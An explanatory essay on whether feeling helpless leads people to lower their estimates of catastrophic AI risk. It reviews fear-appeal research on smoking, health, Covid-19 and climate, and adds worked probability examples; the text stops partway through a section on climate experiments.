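# Perceived helplessness and estimates of catastrophic AI risk

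## What the question asks and what would count as bias

An *AI catastrophe* is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Some AI researchers and some members of the public think advanced AI could cause one. The psychologist David Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that there is no close reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to calculate the probability, so people argue from loose analogies and their estimates differ widely. The numbers that surveys and forecasters report are therefore judgements, which many things can bias. One of these may be a sense of having no control. People who think that nobody can stop a threat may come to think it less likely, because believing in it is painful or does them no good. Most of the research on this effect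 concerns health, climate change and nuclear war, and it is much less clear whether the effect also occurs with AI.

Suppose two people, Ruth and Tom, both believe that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. Ruth concludes that a catastrophe is likely, because companies are building something nobody can control. Tom concludes that the talk of catastrophe must be exaggerated, because somebody would be stopping it if the danger were that serious. He also sees no point in worrying about something he can't change.

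Ruth and Tom share what psychologists would call *perceived helplessness*, the belief that nothing one can do, alone or with others, would make the threat less likely. Ruth has moved from this to *fatalism*, the belief that a bad outcome is coming whatever anyone does, which implies a high probability. Tom may instead be showing a *helplessness discount*, which means he has lowered his estimate because the threat seems unstoppable. That would be *motivated reasoning*, or handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. But Tom also gave an argument that might fully explain his estimate, and nobody could tell from the estimate alone whether it does.

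Helplessness can also have several sources. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one is able to take a given action, and *response efficacy* is the belief that the action would reduce the threat. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How do self-exempt beliefs affect intentions to quit smoking?*, measured both in 488 Chinese men who smoked. For response efficacy, they asked for agreement with "If I quit smoking, I will live a longer and healthier life", and for self-efficacy, with "I am confident that I can quit smoking successfully". Many smokers could agree with one statement but not the other. A third belief matters for AI, because hardly anyone imagines preventing a catastrophe alone. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group, such as a movement or a government, can act effectively. All three beliefs can be wrong about *tractability*, which is how much feasible action would actually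 reduce the risk.

### Probability, severity, worry and action

A *probability estimate* is a person's stated chance that an event will happen. It differs from a judgement of severity (how bad the event would be), from worry, and from willingness to act. These four are often correlated, so researchers sometimes use one as a proxy for another, but a person can be high on some and low on others. For example, someone may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and regard it as the worst thing that could happen, yet worry little and do nothing because no available action seems worth the trouble.

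Willingness to act is the worst stand-in of the four, because a sensible person won't take an action that would not work, however likely the danger. Ruth may decline to sign a petition because she thinks it would be useless, and Tom may decline because he thinks the warnings are overblown, but a count of signatures would treat them the same.

Worry is little better. A person can stop worrying about something without having changed their mind about whether it will happen.

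Some scales combine the outcomes into one score before analysis. Zhang and colleagues used protection motivation theory, a standard account of how people respond to warnings, and gave each smoker a single score for "threat appraisal". They averaged perceived vulnerability (how exposed to harm the smoker feels) with perceived severity, then subtracted the perceived rewards of smoking. That may be a reasonable way to predict who will try to quit, but a smoker whose score falls may now think harm is less likely, think it is less serious, or enjoy cigarettes more. The score can't show a helplessness discount because it can't isolate a change in perceived probability.

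Tom's word, "exaggerated", has a similar problem, because he has rejected a message without giving a number. If a campaigner puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% and Tom thinks it is 40%, he can call the claim exaggerated and still hold a very high estimate. So if people in an experiment dismiss a frightening message after learning that they can do nothing about the danger, their dismissal doesn't show how likely they now think the danger is.

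### What a consistent person would conclude

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a low estimate can't be checked against it. Another test is consistency, which starts from how an estimate should change when a person learns only that a threat is intractable.

Let C stand for an AI catastrophe within some period, say this century, and let A stand for serious preventive action, such as an enforced international limit on the most dangerous development. Either A happens or it does not, so

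P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A).

Here P(C|A) is the probability of catastrophe given that serious action happens, and P(C|not A) is the probability given that it does not. Both are *conditional estimates*, meaning probabilities given a stated assumption. The formula is a weighted average of the two. Anyone who gives one overall figure for the chance of catastrophe is therefore combining their views on how dangerous unrestricted AI is, whether anyone will restrict it, and how well that would work.

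Some invented numbers help. Suppose a person thinks that unrestricted development carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, so P(C|not A) = 0.30, and that serious action is as likely as not, so P(A) = 0.5. Suppose first that action works well and would bring the chance down to 5%. Then

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175.

Now suppose the person learns that action barely works, and would bring the chance down only to 28%. Then

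P(C) = 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.29.

The bad news about the remedy raised the overall estimate from 17.5% to 29%. The estimate for unrestricted development stayed at 30%, because the news gives no information about how dangerous development would be without the remedy.

Rearranging the formula shows why this holds beyond the example:

P(C) = P(C|not A) − P(A) × [P(C|not A) − P(C|A)].

The overall risk is the risk without action minus a rescue term. The bracket in that term is tractability, the amount by which this person thinks action would reduce the risk. As the bracket shrinks towards zero, so does the rescue term, and the overall estimate rises towards the risk without action, which is 30%. It can exceed 30% only if action makes things worse.

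P(A) could change too. People who hear that nothing works may give up, which lowers P(A) and shrinks the rescue term further, or they may try harder, which has the opposite effect. But in the example, even if action became certain, the overall estimate would be 28%, still well above 17.5%.

Low collective efficacy has much the same effect on the estimate, but for a different reason. A person may think that an international limit would work but that governments will never agree on one. If P(A) is 0.1 and action is as effective as first assumed, the overall estimate is 27.5%. Low self-efficacy should leave the estimate about where it was, because one person's inability to affect the outcome hardly changes the odds for the world.

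So if people receive news only about tractability and then lower their overall estimate, or their estimate for unrestricted development, that indicates a helplessness discount. The last two rows of the table, which are also invented, show what this might look like.

| What the person believes | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C given not A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action works | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
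| Action barely works | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Action would work, but governments will not agree on it | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Action barely works, with a large helplessness discount | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.115 |
| Action barely works, with a smaller discount | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, the person's overall estimate rises from 17.5% to 20%. That is the right direction, but it should have reached 29%. It fell short because the person's estimate for unrestricted development dropped from 30% to 21% for no good reason. Researchers who asked only for the overall estimate would miss this discount, because the overall estimate still rose. To detect it, they would have to ask for the conditional estimate as well.

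The same test works in the other direction. If the estimate for unrestricted development rises after news about the remedy alone, or if the overall estimate exceeds the estimate for unrestricted development, then helplessness has inflated the risk estimate, perhaps through despair.

The condition "with no other news" is hard to meet, because evidence that a threat is intractable is often also evidence about the threat itself. If a safety method fails because AI systems have learned to get round it, the failure is news about the systems, and the estimated risk from unrestricted development should rise. If nobody can design a safeguard because the dangerous systems are many decades away and nobody knows what they will look like, a lower estimate for this century may be right. News that a proposed treaty has no workable means of enforcement comes closer to meeting the condition.

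"Not A" can itself be a mild sign of safety, since a world in which nobody takes serious action may be one in which the warning signs never appeared. Once a person believes that action is futile, they can explain inaction without assuming the signs never appeared, so it no longer reassures them. Their estimate for unrestricted development might therefore rise slightly even with no news about AI itself, but a fall would still need explaining.

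A low estimate is not suspicious in itself. Nobody could stop a nearby star from exploding, and an astronomer who puts the chance of that this century at nearly zero is not in denial. Similarly, a person may think that nobody could prevent an AI catastrophe and that the chance of one is 1%. That estimate is discounted only if the person would have given a higher one had they thought the catastrophe preventable.

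### Why a correlation would not show bias

The obvious study is to ask many people how helpless they feel about AI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and check whether those who feel more helpless give lower estimates. Research on Covid-19 shows why that result, if found, should not be called a helplessness discount.

Jankowski, Sik and Job (2025), in *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs*, studied the belief that the world is fixed and that people can't do much to change it, which psychologists call an entity belief about the world. In March 2021 they surveyed 181 Americans. Those with a stronger entity belief were less inclined to think that Covid-19 was a real threat (a correlation of −0.25) and that their own precautions made a difference (−0.26). They were also less willing to get vaccinated. A helplessness discount would produce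 this pattern, but the relationship is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in perceived threat. The threat scores also aren't probabilities, because the ten-item scale covered severity as well. Its items included "Covid-19 is a real threat" and "Negative consequences of Covid-19 are minor".

Jankowski and colleagues then tried to produce the effect. In four experiments they shifted people's beliefs about whether the world can change and tested whether this changed their beliefs about a pandemic. When the first experiment, on Covid-19, did not reproduce the survey pattern, they switched to an imaginary pandemic, in case two years of living with the real one had fixed people's opinions. They also strengthened the manipulation and enlarged the sample. Across the survey and the four experiments, with 1,663 participants in all, they repeatedly found the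 correlation but not the causal effect. The experiments manipulated a very general outlook, so they don't rule out that helplessness about one particular threat lowers belief in it. They do show that the correlation was weak evidence of a cause.

Part of the trouble may be that an entity belief is not only a belief about control. Someone who believes the world never changes much can infer that a sudden upheaval is unlikely, without any wish to feel better. Similarly, someone who thinks history will continue much as before, whatever people do, could easily score as helpless on a questionnaire and also doubt that AI is about to cause a catastrophe.

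Causation may also run the other way. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to find out what anyone could do about it, and may tell a survey that nothing would help. Or someone who has done nothing may believe that nothing would have worked because this justifies their inaction. Jankowski and colleagues tested a version of this in a sixth study. They asked 410 people to imagine either following protective measures or failing to, and found no sign that participants' beliefs about the world shifted to justify the behaviour.

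The order of events is harder to dismiss with smokers. Zhang and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the beliefs smokers use to play down the risk shape their behaviour or follow from it. Some researchers have found that smokers who hold such beliefs in one round of a survey are less likely to have tried to quit by the next. Others followed smokers over three rounds and found that the beliefs changed after the behaviour did, with people who quit dropping their rationalisations and those who relapsed keeping them. A single survey would show the same correlation whichever changed first.

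Or a third belief may produce both the helplessness and the low estimate. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, describes what he and many colleagues used to think. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, so the danger did not feel pressing. Because it was so far off, it would probably look quite unlike current systems, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safeguards for it. A survey in those years would have recorded Bengio as doubtful about both the danger and the remedy, and his belief about timing could explain both answers.

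### "Someone would be stopping it"

Tom's argument is common, and it is a real inference. Guillaumier, Bonevski and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Exempting Beliefs and Intention to Quit Smoking*, put a version of it to 354 smokers receiving welfare aid in Sydney in 2012. Of these, 32% agreed that "If smoking was so bad for you, the government would ban tobacco sales", while only 9% agreed that smoking can't be all that harmful because lots of doctors and nurses smoke. The researchers class the statement about the government with beliefs that make the dangers of smoking seem ordinary. Smokers with no plans to quit held such beliefs more strongly than the rest, but the researchers warn that having no plans to quit may have come before the beliefs. The figures also don't show which smokers wanted an excuse and which really expected the government to protect them.

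Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on Sanford Goldberg's account of when it is reasonable to think "if that were true I would have heard about it by now". Goldberg sets five conditions: a source looks into such matters, it would reliably find out and pass on the news, enough time has passed, the source has stayed silent, and the listener would have noticed a report. When all five hold, silence is evidence, and people sensibly rely on it every day, as when they assume without checking that the capital is still standing.

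Governments have kept cigarettes legal while knowing that they kill, so the absence of a ban is very weak evidence about how harmful they are. Government inaction on AI also seems to be weak evidence that the risk is low. The danger is new, so governments may not have had enough time to act. They also have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to safety, such as fear of falling behind a rival. And prominent researchers, including Bengio, have issued public warnings. Inaction is still some evidence, though, so someone who trusts their government to act on serious dangers may lower their estimate somewhat without being biased.

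How much they may lower it depends on what they think governments can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Tom starts with a 30% credence that the warnings are right. He thinks that if they are right, governments would by now have clamped down with probability 0.6, and that if they are wrong, governments would have done so with probability 0.1, for other reasons. He sees no clampdown. By Bayes' rule his credence should fall to

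(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16.

That drop is large and justified. But Tom also believes that nobody can control AI. If he thinks that governments mostly see this too and would seldom try, the 0.6 has to come down. At 0.15, the same observation lowers his estimate only from 30% to about 29%. The more helpless he thinks everyone is, the less their inaction can reassure him. His argument can still work if he supposes that governments would try even where they were bound to fail, but he can't treat their helplessness as a further reason for calm.

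### Denial as a proposal

Writers on AI risk have often suggested that people who dismiss the danger are protecting themselves from the thought of it. Bengio writes that researchers find it painful to consider that their work could be greatly destructive, and that human nature leads them to brush such thoughts aside or to find "comfort in reassuring arguments". The motive he describes concerns self-image and career, which is different from helplessness, and he says that people on both sides of the debate, himself included, may be biased. He reports that he looked the other way for years. He also says that OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, released in late 2022 and early 2023, performed far better than he had expected, and that he cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His earlier low concern could have come from the motive he describes or from not yet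 having seen this evidence, and it is hard to separate the two.

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Its undated page *The difficult psychology of existential risk* lists denial, cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) and normalcy bias (the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual) among the reasons people don't believe in the risk. Further down, it describes powerlessness as something people feel once they have taken the danger seriously. This is the same order of events as Ruth's, and close to the opposite of a helplessness discount. Neither Bengio nor PauseAI asked anyone for a probability, before or after telling them that nothing could be done.

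## Two theories of how people respond to threats they cannot stop

Psychologists have studied denial for decades as one of several responses to frightening messages, mostly about health. Much of this work draws on protection motivation theory and the extended parallel process model. Both are meant to explain why people follow or ignore advice, and they include probability estimates only as a step in that explanation. Working out what either theory implies about someone like Tom, who feels helpless and gives a low estimate, therefore takes some care.

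### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. In the revised version, a person who hears a warning appraises both the threat and their means of coping with it. To appraise the threat, they consider how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely they are to suffer it (vulnerability, which many researchers call susceptibility). Against these they set the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the pleasure of smoking. To appraise coping, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy), and set against these its cost in money, effort or discomfort. In outline:

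threat appraisal = severity + vulnerability − rewards of doing nothing

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of acting

If both come out high, the person is motivated to protect themselves, which researchers usually measure as an intention to act.

Protection motivation theory treats vulnerability, its closest concept to a probability estimate, as an input. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 student smokers made-up educational essays and measured their intentions to stop smoking. The researchers varied how likely and how serious the essays said smoking-related illnesses were, how much they said quitting would help, and how much control they said smokers had over their habit. Both a higher stated probability of illness and being told that quitting works strengthened the students' intentions to stop. Balla and Hagger (2024),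 in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, likewise describe the theory's purpose as predicting whether people take part in health behaviours.

Neither sum makes perceived vulnerability depend on the coping appraisal. A smoker who learns that quitting would not help him should lose his motivation to quit, but the theory does not predict that he will think lung cancer any less likely. The theory can therefore explain inaction among people who feel helpless without assuming that they have lowered their estimate of the risk.

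The arithmetic behind this is easiest to see in a related theory, Stephen Sutton's 1982 model, in which people choose the action with the best expected result. TheoryHub's *Protection Motivation Theory*, an entry in a Newcastle University reference work, groups this model with Rogers's theory and others that treat health decisions as a weighing of costs and benefits. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) explains that a central quantity in Sutton's model is the difference between the chance of harm if a person carries on as before and the chance if they follow the advice. That difference is tractability, the bracket in the formula for P(C), applied to one person's health.

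Suppose one smoker thinks he has a 40% chance of serious lung disease if he continues and 38% if he quits, while another thinks her chances are 4% and 2%. Both think quitting would lower their risk by two percentage points, so if they dread the disease and enjoy smoking equally, they have equally good reason to carry on. Researchers who recorded only who quit would miss that he thinks the disease is ten times as likely as she does if they keep smoking.

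Rogers later studied what people do instead of protecting themselves. Patricia Rippetoe and Rogers (1987), in *Effects of Components of Protection-Motivation Theory*, had women students read essays about breast cancer. The essays differed in how they described the threat, the effectiveness of breast self-examination and the reader's ability to carry it out. Rippetoe and Rogers then measured several ways of coping. They classed planning to do the examination as adaptive. They classed three responses as maladaptive because none of them does anything about the danger: avoidance (not thinking about cancer), wishful thinking (such as hoping for a new cure) and fatalism (accepting whatever comes). The more threatening essay strengthened both kinds of coping, so fear alone did not lead the women to favor the adaptive kind.

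These maladaptive responses have different implications for probability estimates. A woman who avoids thinking about cancer may give the same estimate as before if asked. Hoping for a cure might lower her estimated risk of dying from the disease but shouldn't affect her estimated risk of getting it. Fatalism goes with a high estimate if it means expecting the worst, but a person can also accept "whatever comes" without a view of what that will be. Someone who scored high on all three could still estimate her risk accurately.

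### The extended parallel process model

Allen and Witte point out that protection motivation theory explains when frightening messages succeed but does little to explain how they fail. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to fill that gap. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), she adopted Howard Leventhal's idea that frightened people may try to control the danger or their fear, and explained which they will try to control.

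In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) explains that a person who receives a warning first appraises the severity of the threat and their own susceptibility to it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, the process stops there and the person ignores the message. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, so efficacy should have been high, but the public hardly responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average.

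If the threat seems serious and likely, the person becomes afraid and then appraises both kinds of efficacy. Someone who thinks "I'm at risk of skin cancer, but sunscreen will protect me" tries to control the danger by buying sunscreen. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help may instead try to reduce the fear, for instance by refusing to think about skin cancer. In the model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear.

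People switch from one kind of response to the other at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. If efficacy is high, they never reach it, and a scarier message makes them more willing to act. If efficacy is very low, they reach it almost at once. If efficacy is moderate, they cope well as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. This is hard to test directly because threat and efficacy have no common unit, so a researcher can't predict how much threat will outweigh a given level of efficacy. In 1995, Witte described the critical point as unexplored.

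People who are controlling their fear reject the message, and Witte counts three responses as rejection. In defensive avoidance, a person avoids the subject or pushes it out of mind. In denial, or minimisation, they play the threat down. In reactance, they turn against the message because they think somebody is trying to manipulate them.

### Does the model predict a lower probability estimate?

Only denial clearly involves a helplessness discount. Allen and Witte give the example of a person who thinks they are in no danger of skin cancer because "it won't happen to me", and Witte suggests that people living next to a nuclear reactor may "minimize or deny any chances of an accident". The reactor's neighbours would be showing a helplessness discount if they had given a higher estimate before they concluded that nothing could protect them.

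Witte imagines other neighbours who respond differently, by avoiding the thought that they live beside a reactor. They might still give a high estimate of the risk if a surveyor made them think about it.

Reactance is directed at the messenger. A person who feels manipulated may trust the message less and so lower their estimate of the risk, but they may also resent a message they believe. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, mention a four-country study of cigarette warning labels in which smokers who reacted against the labels more strongly were slightly more likely to try to quit. Those smokers seem unlikely to have persuaded themselves that cigarettes were safe.

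The model allows a helplessness discount but does not require one. It does not specify which of the three responses a given person will choose, so a study that finds more "defensive responses" among people with low efficacy supports the model without showing whether or how their probability estimates changed.

Denial is also hard to detect with a questionnaire. A person must see the threat as likely and severe to become frightened, and that fear sets off the denial. If denial succeeds, the threat no longer seems likely, and the person's answers look like those of someone who never took the warning seriously. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, stress that earlier theories put everyone who did not follow the advice into one "no response" group, which mixed people whom the message never reached with people who were controlling their fear. A single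 measurement of susceptibility has the same weakness. The radon householders and the reactor neighbours might both put their risk near zero, and only a measurement taken before the neighbours convinced themselves they were safe could distinguish the two groups.

Some researchers who build on the model assume that people can feel helpless and still see a high risk. Ferrara and colleagues describe the risk perception attitude framework, which Rajiv Rimal and Kevin Real published in 2003. It sorts people into four groups by whether they see their risk and their efficacy as high or low. People who see their risk as high and their efficacy as low form the "avoidance" group. If helplessness reliably lowered perceived risk, these people would soon move into the "indifference" group, whose members see both as low.

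Witte's own sorting of hazards raises the same doubt. She loosely matched the psychologist Paul Slovic's findings on which hazards people dread and which they find unfamiliar to threat and efficacy. Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and fallout from nuclear weapons were high in threat and low in efficacy. People felt they could do little about these hazards but still dreaded them. Dread isn't a probability estimate, so people may still have lowered their probability estimates, but their dread suggests that any denial was far from complete.

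### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly with *fear appeals*, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to follow advice. Several meta-analyses have combined the results of many such experiments. Most report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

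Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals combined with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, as the model predicts. Their analysis covered 96 published and unpublished studies, and Allen and Witte's 2004 article, an abridged French translation, reports the effects as correlations. Stronger fear appeals went with more defensive responses (0.20) as well as more favourable attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15). People who responded more defensively were less likely to accept the advice (−0.18). Stronger efficacy messages went with weaker defensive responses, but the correlation was only −0.11, so efficacy accounted for about 1% of the variation. The measures of defensiveness covered avoidance and reactance as well as denial.

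Of the large meta-analyses, this one is the most informative about perceived susceptibility, because many of the experimenters measured it after the message to check that the message had worked. Messages that stressed people's vulnerability raised their sense of being vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.30, so frightening messages do not generally make people think the danger less likely. But this average pools people who heard about a good remedy with people who heard about a poor one, and a helplessness discount would appear only in a comparison between the two groups.

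The model's distinctive claim is that threat and efficacy interact, so that a stronger threat makes people more likely to accept advice only when efficacy is high. Witte and Allen found no significant interaction. Ferrara and colleagues report that a simpler additive model, in which threat and efficacy have separate effects, fitted the results best. Among people who heard a weak remedy, those who heard a strong threat accepted the advice more than those who heard a weak threat. Witte's model predicts equally low acceptance in both groups. Witte and Allen caution that this comparison included few studies, so it may have missed a real interaction.

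Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that poor methods had made earlier findings unclear. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Six studies qualified. In these, more threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and more efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Witte had predicted this interaction, though six studies are limited evidence for it. Because the outcome was behaviour, the result doesn't distinguish people who denied the threat from people who believed in it but saw no point in acting.

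In a later experiment, *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* (2019) randomly assigned college students to messages about influenza with high or low threat and high or low efficacy, and checked 30 days later who had got vaccinated. The high-threat message raised perceived susceptibility, severity and fear. The high-efficacy message improved attitudes and intentions whatever the level of threat. Neither message affected vaccination, and the interaction between threat and efficacy did not appear. An experiment of this design can also test for a helplessness discount with little extra work, by comparing perceived susceptibility between students who heard that the vaccine works well and students who heard that it doesn't.

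The largest of these analyses, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 on average. Messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43) than messages without one (0.21), but both effects were clearly positive. The researchers looked for signs that fear appeals backfire and found no circumstances in which they reliably did. They also compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found hardly any difference (−0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way). If many people had passed a critical point between moderate and high fear, the more frightening messages should have done worse.

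This counts against the idea that fear without a remedy generally makes people reject the advice. It is much weaker evidence about probability estimates, because Tannenbaum and colleagues included only attitudes, intentions and behaviour as outcomes. In their analysis, susceptibility refers to whether the message stressed the reader's personal risk. They also note that only 71 of the 248 samples had a direct measure of fear.

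Leaving an efficacy statement out of a message doesn't necessarily make people feel helpless. Witte expects people who hear nothing about efficacy to rely on experience and prior beliefs. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help, so leaving this out of the message hardly makes him feel helpless.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) came closer to studying helplessness because it separated messages that didn't mention efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. It also separated response efficacy from self-efficacy, which Tannenbaum and colleagues had combined. The analysis covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. The table shows how far the fear appeals moved intentions and behaviour, in standard deviations, depending on the efficacy information in the message.

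| Information in the message | Response efficacy (does it work?) | Self-efficacy (can you do it?) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| None | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Negative | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Only telling people that the action works (response efficacy) made a statistically significant difference. Telling them that they were able to do it (self-efficacy) had no detectable effect, and telling them that the action did not work or was hard to do did not significantly backfire. The results for these negative messages rest on just 17 comparisons for response efficacy and 10 for self-efficacy. Researchers rarely test such messages, probably because they think it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves.

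The finding about self-efficacy is less secure than the table suggests. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one suitable study that had varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy, a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux on messages urging women to exercise. Its results, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fit no theory well. The frightening message had its largest effect (1.42) on women who were told nothing about efficacy, and no effect (−0.11) on women who were told only that they could manage the exercise. Each comparison included only 40 women, so much of this pattern could be due to chance.

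Bigsby and Albarracín used intentions and behaviour as outcomes, so their results don't show what happened to perceived susceptibility either. For some of the negative messages, though, we can work out how it should have changed. In one study they included, the message warned that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. Someone who relies on condoms should conclude that their own risk is higher than they had thought, just as bad news about the remedy raised the overall estimate in the invented AI example. If they felt safer instead, that would be a sign of a helplessness discount.

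One smaller experiment did measure the relevant beliefs after giving people a threat with or without a remedy. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 230 people, most of them in Mexico, to one of three versions of an online Red Cross and Red Crescent course about heart disease, cancer and other illnesses linked to unhealthy habits. One version described only the dangers. The other two also explained that the illnesses were preventable and gave practical advice, one before the section on dangers and the other after it. Participants then rated their susceptibility, the severity of the illnesses and their own efficacy, and answered questions about denial, such as whether the information "has been exaggerated".

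The three versions produced no significant differences. People who heard only about the dangers did not deny them more than people who also heard what to do. Across all participants, those who felt more able to protect themselves scored higher on denial, the opposite of what the extended parallel process model predicts. But the denial score was unreliable because it rested on two questions whose answers did not agree well. Moussaoui and colleagues also added ratings of severity and susceptibility together, so a small change in perceived probability could have gone unnoticed. As with the smokers, most people already know that exercise and vegetables are good for them, so the danger-only version may not have made anyone feel helpless.

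Defensive thinking also has causes other than helplessness. Allen and Witte describe a 1992 experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken in which people scrutinised the frightening parts of a health message but not the reassuring parts, especially when the danger applied to them. The message was about coffee, which most people could give up if they had to. The participants seem to have disliked the conclusion itself, and perhaps the thought of going without coffee.

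De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), in *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk*, argue that defensive thinking can contribute to persuasion, whereas Witte argues that it hinders it. A person who badly wants to feel safe has a motive to look for flaws in the case for the threat, but also to believe in any remedy offered. This effect depends on there being a remedy, so it is a doubtful guide to how people respond to threats that seem unstoppable.

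### From personal health to a collective threat

A typical fear appeal concerns a danger to the reader's own body and recommends something the reader can do about it, whereas a warning about AI catastrophe concerns everyone and often comes with no advice that an ordinary person could follow. If the extended parallel process model is taken literally, most people who believe such a warning would be in the group with high threat and low efficacy, and would control their fear. But this prediction applies only to people the warning has frightened, and Tom may not have been frightened. He may be more like the householders who ignored radon, in which case giving him something to do would not change his estimate.

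Denial would also have to take a different form. A smoker can accept that smoking kills and still think it won't kill him, but nobody can expect to survive human extinction. To feel safe from it, a person has to believe that it won't happen, or at least not in their lifetime. The wish to feel safe might therefore distort estimates of whether AI will cause extinction more than it distorts estimates of whether smoking kills. But people may find it harder to deny a danger to everyone than to assume they will be spared. Health experiments can't show which of these effects matters more, because their questions about susceptibility are about the respondent's own risk.

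Low efficacy also means something different when the remedy depends on other people. Someone who ignores a petition about AI may doubt only that her own signature matters, and still believe that governments could prevent a catastrophe if they tried, whereas someone who refuses sunscreen because she thinks it useless doubts the remedy itself. Neither theory obviously accounts for the belief that governments could act. Witte quotes a survey taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. She reads this as a wish for more control. But the authorities would have held much of that control, so people may have wanted a reason to trust them.

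Witte's treatment of protest is harder to apply to AI. She lists "angry protests", a form of reactance, among the ways a reactor's neighbours might control their fear. But protest is one of the few things people can do about a reactor, and it sometimes works. The same is true of AI, where campaigners such as PauseAI regard public pressure as the way to reduce the danger. A researcher who applied Witte's categories unchanged would count the people who worked hardest to stop AI development as defensive, along with those who denied it was dangerous.

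Some researchers have tried to extend the model beyond the individual. Ferrara and colleagues describe a study that added collective efficacy and social stigma to the model. The researchers asked 400 people living near a mission hospital in Namibia about caring for people with HIV and children orphaned by AIDS. The threat was partly to the community, but a household could still take a definite action.

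The Covid-19 pandemic was a more clearly collective threat. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, researchers gave about 370 people articles that varied the threat and the efficacy of protective measures. The more threatening article raised perceived threat slightly, from 16.5 to 16.9 on the study's scale, and did not change people's intentions. The high-efficacy article made people more confident that they could follow the measures, but not that the measures would work. A similar experiment on AI could have the same problem, because it would need to change beliefs about whether a remedy works.

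Fear appeals also seem to have less effect on public issues. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure for environmental and social topics was higher, at 0.24, but it came from 13 samples and was very uncertain. Weak effects could result from denial or from a correct belief that one household's recycling makes little difference, and these figures can't separate the two because the studies measured intentions and behaviour. Climate researchers have since tested for denial more directly by pairing dire messages with hopeful or hopeless accounts of the solution and asking whether people still believed in the problem.

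## Experiments that changed the solution and measured belief in the problem

Experimenters can test for a helplessness discount directly by describing the same threat to everyone, varying what they say about the solution, and asking how strongly people believe in the threat. The best-known attempt, on global warming, is in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley. The paper also reports a second experiment on why dire messages might make people doubt the problem.

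### A dire message with and without solutions

In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their *belief in a just world*, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. They rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Everyone then read a news article that opened with the same data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Half the students read a version that ended with warnings of apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technologies that could reduce carbon emissions.

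Students who read about solutions became more open to believing in global warming, while those who read an apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world.

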